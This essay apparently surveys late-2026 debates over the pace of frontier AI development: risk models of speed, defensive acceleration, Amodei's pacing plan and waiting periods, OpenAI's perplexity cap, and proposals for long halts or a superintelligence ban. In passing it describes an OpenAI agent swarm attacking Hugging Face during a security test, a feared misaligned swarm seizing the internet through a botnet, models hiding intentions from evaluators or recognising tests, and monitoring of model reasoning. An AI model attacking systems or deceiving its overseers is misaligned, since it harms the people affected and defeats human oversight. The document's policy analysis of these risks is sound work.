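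A positive safest speed doesn't by itself show whether current development is too slow or too fast. If the ten levels have a state risk of 1% a year and a transition risk of the same size, with z = 2, then X = 0.1/v + 0.1v, and the safest speed is exactly the normal one. If the transition risk is ten times larger, X = 0.1/v + v, and the safest speed is about a third of normal. Slowing to that speed would cut the probability of catastrophe from 67% to 47%.

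A good policy response can make speed safer than the formula alone implies. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner imposes stricter rules when dangers arrive faster. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as z is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which can be well above 1. However, this result relies on safety measures that can cover more experiments at no extra cost. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works like that, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Expert testing of AI models is more like protective equipment, since someone examining one model can't examine another at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they offer only limited lessons about transition risk, and that the tendency for speed to lower risk would probably disappear in other plausible models.

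### Which kind of risk AI poses

People who want faster AI mostly point to state risks that AI might end, usually nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observed that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* adds that a pause makes lasting stagnation more likely. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* applies the state-risk argument to AI itself. It argues that if safe development takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI's risks, so slowing down may be the biggest risk of all. But this assumes that haste doesn't make any of the steps more dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

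Critics of haste worry most about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. This danger arises with the system itself and depends on what developers have understood and tested by the time the system becomes powerful, and waiting beforehand does not add to it. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI, so he thought faster progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also lean toward classifying AI risk as transition risk. Their slides for a January 2025 conference list building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example, alongside work in a frontier virology laboratory.

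Their own estimate of the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so a ten-year delay adds about 1% to the probability of catastrophe from everything other than AI. The delay would offset this if it lowered the probability of catastrophe from AI by one percentage point. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous would need only a slight improvement to reach that threshold, while someone who thinks it almost harmless could never reach it. The 0.1% figure comes from an assumption in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, so it is not a measurement either. At 1% a year, the same delay would add about 9.5%.

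AI can also create state risks. A model that helps people build weapons is dangerous for as long as someone can misuse it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) include both state and transition risk. Both use an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% probability of catastrophe if development is not slowed. They attribute half of the cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, to state risk and half to transition risk with z = 1. If developers learned nothing from extra time, halving the speed would double the state half and raise the probability to 87.5%, while doubling the speed would lower it to about 65%.

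In both models, however, safety knowledge grows with time, which reduces the hazard at every level of capability. A slower path then has more months of danger, but less risk in each. The equal split is a modelling choice. Both models also exclude any risk after AI surpasses the top human experts, on the assumption that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors.

There is reason to expect z to be above 1 for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Governments and safety researchers have limited attention, so each decision would probably get less of it. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured z.

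The state-risk result holds only if everything that affects danger speeds up together. Training frontier models faster does not make courts or parliaments work faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is technology, t is time, and the denominator represents protections that improve with time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 13.5% chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 3/2, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) likewise finds that waiting is more valuable when people need time to build institutions or safety techniques, particularly if harms become harder to mitigate once a technology is widely used.

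Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that nothing in their paper supports opposing all large sacrifices of consumption for safety, a position they say might be read into Andreessen's manifesto. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. If governments never regulate well, faster growth may lower risk less, or even raise it.

### Speeding up defences first

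Even for technology in general, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research. General acceleration raises v in the formula, while selective acceleration lowers h because the world has better protection by the time it reaches a given level of technology. Someone can therefore support selective acceleration while wanting frontier development to slow down.

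Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which favours technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he applies the idea to a well-known scenario in which superintelligence destroys humanity within a few years. He objects that the AI's powers leap ahead in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but says a world with such cures would have far greater powers. This is a good objection to the scenario's assumption that defences barely improve. However, people would still have to install the defences before an attack, and a scientific breakthrough doesn't ensure that.

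The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, focuses on the order in which technologies arrive. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that AI will not, by default, solve the most important problems first or neutralise its own risks. They want the United States to deliberately accelerate beneficial and defensive technologies. IFP says it is studying the funding, incentives and regulatory changes that could get defences ready in time. Their essay introduces *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection that also identifies barriers outside AI. For example, new clean-energy projects will probably face repeated vetoes from conservation groups, which a better AI model would not remove. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange thinks that AI-enabled defence against biological threats still lacks a specific enough strategy.

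Another proposal is to speed up AI tools for existential security, a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Some of these tools would forecast dangers, check facts, automate alignment research or screen for dangerous pathogens. Others would help rivals negotiate agreements and verify that everyone keeps them, which could make a coordinated slowdown easier. Supporters can gather data, build software and recruit users in advance, so that a tool becomes useful as soon as general models are good enough. A small group can do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require many developers to agree.

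Sceptics reply that companies and governments will pay for forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, so outside effort should go mainly to safety research. That is a reasonable view of where money does most good, but getting the tools even a few months sooner could matter if it put a defence in place before the threat it addresses. The tools also carry risks, since better coordination could help a small group seize power.

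### One model for attack and defence

A general model has no purely defensive version, as the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found illustrate. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, cites the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 warning that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Nielsen extends the warning to perfectly obedient AI, which could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. This is a strong objection to any plan to train more capable models in the expectation that defenders will benefit most.

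The case for faster development has less force against plans to control who uses a model and when. Lawfare reported in 2026 that Anthropic had restricted its access for cyber defence to a small group, while OpenAI favoured wider distribution with graduated safeguards, an approach it called "controlled acceleration". Both approaches give defenders a head start on attackers. The Lawfare article calls this kind of strategy "differential access", but says neither company has a concrete plan for the organisations that most need protection.

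Suppose criminals need one month to turn a newly released capability into an attack, and hospitals need seven months to find and repair the weaknesses it exposes. The hospitals are then vulnerable for six months. Releasing the next model sooner would not close that gap and may open another before the hospitals have finished. Giving hospitals the model six months before its release would close it, provided they had staff to make the repairs and no rival released an equally capable model in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind on average, which suggests that such a head start is possible but short.

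For some threats, a head start may not be enough. Nielsen points out that it can matter whether a country builds an effective missile shield before or after its rivals acquire long-range missiles. Selective acceleration is meant for such cases. He also considers cheap, easy methods of mass destruction that no defence could stop. If such methods exist, the only protection is to avoid discovering them, and a faster general-purpose AI researcher would make that harder.

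## The case for a slower but continuing frontier

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. Most of its supporters share the hopes of those who want speed, and some run the companies that would have to slow down. They think that capability is now growing faster than developers can learn to control it, and that a modest delay would therefore greatly reduce the danger. In the terms of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, supporters of pacing expect haste to make each step more dangerous and safety knowledge to depend largely on time.

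### Amodei's argument in September 2026

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He therefore accepts that delay harms people. But he calls it reckless to build AI too fast, and says two developments have convinced him that the industry is now doing so.

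The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help build their successors. METR's measurements at Anthropic support this. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes further evidence from Anthropic, a comparison of its models with two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. Over five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. This suggests that AI can already do more than routine coding, though a comparison with two people on one problem can't show how close AI research is to full automation.

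The second development came in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at those figures.

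Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense then, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares research on their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

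That is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but Amodei also wants the public to have more time to decide how to use AI. Legislators could have made good use of extra time in 2023, regardless of how capable the models were then.

He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. He gives no probabilities. Under the background hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, a two-year delay would improve the odds of survival if it cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points, though this threshold does not count the lives that earlier cures would save.

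### From the employees' letter to the endorsements

Employees of AI companies had already used the phrase in Amodei's title for an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the letter as a call to prepare for possible pacing, a weaker demand than an immediate slowdown. He adds that people then debated when pacing would be prudent, and that the Hugging Face attack left many of them far more alarmed.

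Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace after Amodei's September essay, but endorsing it did not require them to slow down. OpenAI went further by matching one of Anthropic's commitments, to admit outside evaluators. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier developer to agree on a method even harder.

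### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, for example from METR, continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

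In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of these agreements to face legal obstacles, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals, and he wants government help. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as the parties can verify compliance.

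Part 2, published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains its five principles, which would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier:

1. Companies must assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
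2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that the government licenses, must test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, internal use or training through a clearly defined procedure.
3. Companies must admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
4. Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
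5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities can stop the training or deployment of those that fail.

Several of these duties begin long before release. A law limited to public products would not cover the internal use of AI, which METR says caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI regulation.

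### How the waiting period would work

Amodei presents the wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. The wait would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helped to design another. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could become longer.

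Suppose the first round of AI-assisted improvement takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before because the models keep getting better at research. Ten rounds would then take slightly less than a year. If developers must wait 90 days before using each model to help build its successor, each round takes at least about three months, and the ten rounds take at least 33 months. With a 60-day wait, they take at least 25 months.

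The wait would therefore keep the rounds from getting ever shorter, but it would still allow four to six a year and would not limit how much each one adds. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, makes a similar criticism in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He thinks the proposed waits would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not prevent a dramatic acceleration. To address his criticism, the agency would have to use its power to extend the wait.

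Because the rule covers only large jumps in capability, a developer might also avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. To stop this, the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, using a good measure of capability.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they can't.

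The first reason applies only to a pause that some countries refuse to join. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. If he would, his objection is mainly that such a pause isn't feasible. The benefits count heavily against a permanent halt but much less against a halt of a few months, so the case against a universal pause rests largely on his belief that AI can be built safely.

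Amodei's own legislation would permit some pauses, since an agency could block a company's frontier training until the company meets a standard. But he rejects an industry-wide halt that would apply regardless of how well each developer manages its models.

Amodei has another reason to keep building, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that it influenced their choice, and those companies become more interested in it. He says this works better when Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate, so the improvement in rivals' practices doesn't justify the extra competition. He also points out that Amodei says the method works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

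### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that developers could use to set common limits. During pretraining, a language model learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To test the model, researchers take N tokens it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually followed. Its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is

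L = −(1/N) Σ ln p,

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better.

OpenAI calculates the score on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table combines the published scores with the abilities that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists for each. The middle column gives the average (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

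| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Pachocki says nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. This is a reason to set a limit in advance, because people can only test for dangers they have thought of.

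He wants better monitoring before developers cross a first common limit. This could come, for example, from a successor to current tools that read a model's written reasoning. The OpenAI essay of 30 November also makes monitoring the main condition for passing the first limit, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI has not proposed a figure or a date for this limit.

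Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining whether they come from more computing power, better methods or research by AI. A cap on computing power would miss better methods. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than computing power alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

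The perplexity score misses much of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki himself says, in the list of weaknesses given by Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. The score also misses changes to the surrounding software, such as those that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. If developers accepted a cap on perplexity alone, they could keep making models more capable by improving reasoning and software.

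It is also unclear whether a limit of 0.68 would permit a moderate advance or a very large one, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If that score is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of a model's avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same step removes only 22%.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from private code. A limit would make this problem worse, because a company close to it would want its model to score badly rather than well, and could choose text that is harder to predict.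 An outside examiner with a secret test set and access to every company's base models would remove much of that temptation.

Pachocki and Amodei also explain the recent acceleration differently. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. If the same is true elsewhere, a waiting period before models can help with research would leave most of the present acceleration in place. The waiting period would matter more later, since Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A cap on capability would apply whether the gains came from automation or from long-term research and computing power.

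The two companies also disagree about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's essay names no one to verify compliance and no penalty for violations, so the company that cheated would gain the most. Amodei has welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, and an agency could use it with other tests to decide when the legal standards he proposes apply.

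### The incumbency objection

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's rules would protect the companies already at the frontier. He argues that these companies can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and then keep everyone else out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, says Anthropic's flotation valued it at about $1.5 trillion and suggests that the evaluators would come from a network the company and its backers control.

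The principles cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that makes video tools with someone else's model would have no new duties. A newcomer training a frontier model would have those duties, but its legal costs would probably be small compared with its computing costs. The waiting period would also slow the leader most, because rivals could catch up while its best model went unused. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask to remain liable after obeying the rules, or to invite states to pass stricter ones.

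The suspicion about evaluators is stronger, because an inspector who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to be lenient. METR has shown some independence by disagreeing with Anthropic about its early-warning threshold. Legislators could bar evaluators with financial ties to the companies they examine, or give the work to a public agency.

Charlie Bullock of the AI law organisation LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. That record is the best evidence against Anthropic's sincerity. Hot Air suspects the company of wanting regulation it can control, whereas Bullock suspects it of wanting as little oversight as possible. He suggests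 writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### The regulator's power

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down. A government might block a company for political reasons or extend a waiting period to help a competitor. Amodei would require a defined procedure, which offers some protection, and legislators could also require published reasons, deadlines and a right to appeal in court. Officials would still have some discretion, because somebody has to judge whether a new model's risks are acceptable.

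Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that the regulator would achieve too little. They argue that scientists do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so case-by-case decisions could give companies official approval to continue dangerous work. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that anyone can specify a risk assessment that an unwilling company could not game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He also thinks the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

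A regulator with broad powers and poor tests could stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Better tests would make both errors less likely, while narrower powers would reduce wrongful bans but increase wrongful approvals.

### Asserting that AI can be built safely

Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it and doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong and needed to stop. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of current systems, but Amodei's claim also covers much more capable ones, for which experience with current systems may be a poor guide.

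A supporter of pacing can reply that nobody has proved the opposite, and that independent tests and a slower pace are ways to find out. This is a good reason to prefer pacing to unrestricted speed, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a pause, since people could also use a pause to find out, with less danger if the answer is bad. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested, so good test results may become less informative as the stakes rise.

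Amodei could make his promise to stop more credible by saying which results would lead Anthropic to stop. For example, a company could commit to halting training if evaluators found that a model hid its intentions during tests and developers could not correct this within a fixed time. Without such a condition, Anthropic alone decides what counts as a reason to stop.

### Prospects for a law

A binding federal law looks unlikely while Trump remains president. Common Dreams called the November 2026 midterm elections a Democratic landslide, though in a fundraising appeal. But Trump opposes a slowdown and has two more years in office, and even a much friendlier Congress could override his veto only with two-thirds of both chambers.

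People who want binding rules also disagree about what those rules should be. Representative Casar and Senator Sanders prefer to ban superintelligence, and Amodei's plan competes with their bill because he rejects a pause. Federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws, is also disputed. Amodei opposes broad preemption, but the industry draft that Bullock criticises would have included some.

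Embedded evaluators may be the most likely of the five principles to pass. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in September, recommends similar steps. The longer wait and the power to block training would be harder to pass, because they directly restrict how fast a company can advance.

Amodei says he intends to make the legislation one of his top priorities and would prefer that Congress pass it. If Congress doesn't act, states can still require risk assessments and incident reports, unless a federal law overrides theirs.

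## The case for a long delay or a ban

Representative Casar and Senator Sanders reject Amodei's plan because they think pacing would still let companies build something that people cannot control. Others have asked governments to delay superintelligence for decades, or to ban it until scientists agree it would be safe. The proposed restrictions differ greatly in length and strictness, but the argument for them is mostly the same.

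### Irreversibility and the burden of proof

Supporters of a long delay or a ban compare two possible mistakes. If governments delay superintelligence and later learn that it would have been safe, they can still build it, but if they allow it and it kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Delay keeps humanity's options open, though the loss is irreversible for patients who die waiting for cures that superintelligence might have provided. Supporters accept that loss because later generations could still have the cures.

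An irreversible failure would also prevent engineers from making AI safe in the usual way, by studying failures and fixing their causes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI.

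Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe. An AI system's goals come from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than from code that developers write. Nobody can read from these numbers what the system's goals are or how it would act in a new situation. Developers have also failed at easier tasks, such as stopping current models from lying to users. Scher and colleagues do not claim to prove that alignment will fail, but they think that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

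The 10% figure rests on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower figure, but even 1% would be far above what regulators accept elsewhere. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

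A simple calculation shows why supporters place the burden of proof on the builder. Let p be the probability that building now causes a catastrophe, C the loss if it does, and D the loss from delaying a system that would have been safe. If waiting would remove the danger, building now is better only when

pC < (1 − p)D, or p < D/(C + D).

If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and the delay would remove all of the danger, going ahead is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1%. If the delay would remove only half of the danger, this limit rises to about 2%. If it would remove none, no probability of catastrophe justifies the delay. The argument for delay therefore needs evidence that people can use the time to reduce the danger, as well as evidence of the danger itself.

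A demand for literal proof could also be impossible to meet, because a superintelligence has no safety record before someone builds it. Most of the proposals require weaker evidence, such as scientific consensus or success with less dangerous systems.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories complained that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols meant to ensure that any system following them was safe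 beyond a reasonable doubt. Outside experts would audit the protocols. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

Nobody imposed one. Companies continued to accelerate and invested heavily in infrastructure, as Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records.

In October 2025, the institute gathered signatures for a much stricter demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* cites leading companies' stated aim of building superintelligence within a decade as the reason. The signatories want a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon from the political right,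 and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser (Hardin, 2026). More than 70,000 people have signed.

The statement sets no duration. It covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep improving weaker models. Its condition of public support means voters could reject a system even if scientists thought it safe. However, the statement provides no way to measure consensus or support, and no threshold at which a model counts as superintelligence. A government would have to settle these questions before it could enforce a ban.

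### An international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. They therefore call for an international halt without waiting for an incident to trigger it. Their colleagues Scher and Abecassis have drafted a treaty that sets out how a halt could work.

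The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is stricter than a freeze at the frontier.

To enforce it, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would begin with sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways.

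The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about four years, and the limit would no longer prevent it. A single invention can speed this up, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

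Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They admit that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. The conditions for lifting the halt could include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

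### Superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China, alarmed by a series of dangerous models, agree to a slowdown that delays it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence poses (Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*).

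The plan, called Plan A, begins with a pause in all new training while the two countries disclose their chips and negotiate. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Companies publish their research but keep their models' weights secret. Training pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match top human geniuses. Those systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres that they should be unable to leave, even if misaligned.

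People allow superintelligence only after they are confident in the results. The year 2040 is therefore a forecast of when they might be ready, and the team would recommend a slower schedule if the work took longer.

The Plan A team considers a complete stop, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative, but prefers Plan A mainly because treaties collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. It also reports the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Someone could secretly train a dangerous system on the rest, and the risk grows the longer the stop lasts.

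*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes an estimate that there is about a 10% chance that a covert project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040. The same estimate gives about a 50% chance that the deal, which is the plan's main safeguard, would dissolve or badly degrade by then, before the plan is complete.

### What the United States could do alone

In August, the same AI Futures Project team published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan for a country whose rivals have not yet agreed to slow down. Its trigger is roughly the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The team's median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would begin aggressive pacing immediately.

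They offer four main options:

1. A temporary pause on all improvements to frontier capability, including internal models. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, and lift the pause once rules for safer training were ready.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. This would leave 5% for advancing capability.
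3. A rule that companies may use AI in AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. That is three times the longest standard wait that Amodei proposes.
4. A limit on the risk each company may create, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The paper's risk limit is far from strict precaution. If three companies each created a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The team is highly uncertain about the real risk and offers these numbers only as an illustration. In its example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% under the limit, with the United States still ahead of China. Someone who refuses to accept a 10% chance of extinction could support the limit only as an emergency measure.

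The emergency measure would also be short. The team thinks China would catch up in about a year if American companies halted, so slowing American development could gain at most about that much time unless China also slowed down.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 3 September 2026, he and Casar announced a bill to ban it. They cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and companies' failure to keep earlier promises to stop when safeguards fell behind (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

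The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced AI development". The pause would end when a new federal agency had clear rules and a procedure for reviewing models. The bill sets no condition for lifting the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it. An individual who violated either could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The United States would use its foreign policy to try to extend the ban worldwide.

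*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The first part of this definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because it covers systems that only match people. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to be AGI. A court might therefore find that the ban covered an existing product. The second part is closer to the danger that worries Sanders and Casar, but the agency would need a reliable way to test for it. If they want to ban only uncontrollable systems, they should narrow the first part before the bill becomes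 law.

### Abundance without superintelligence

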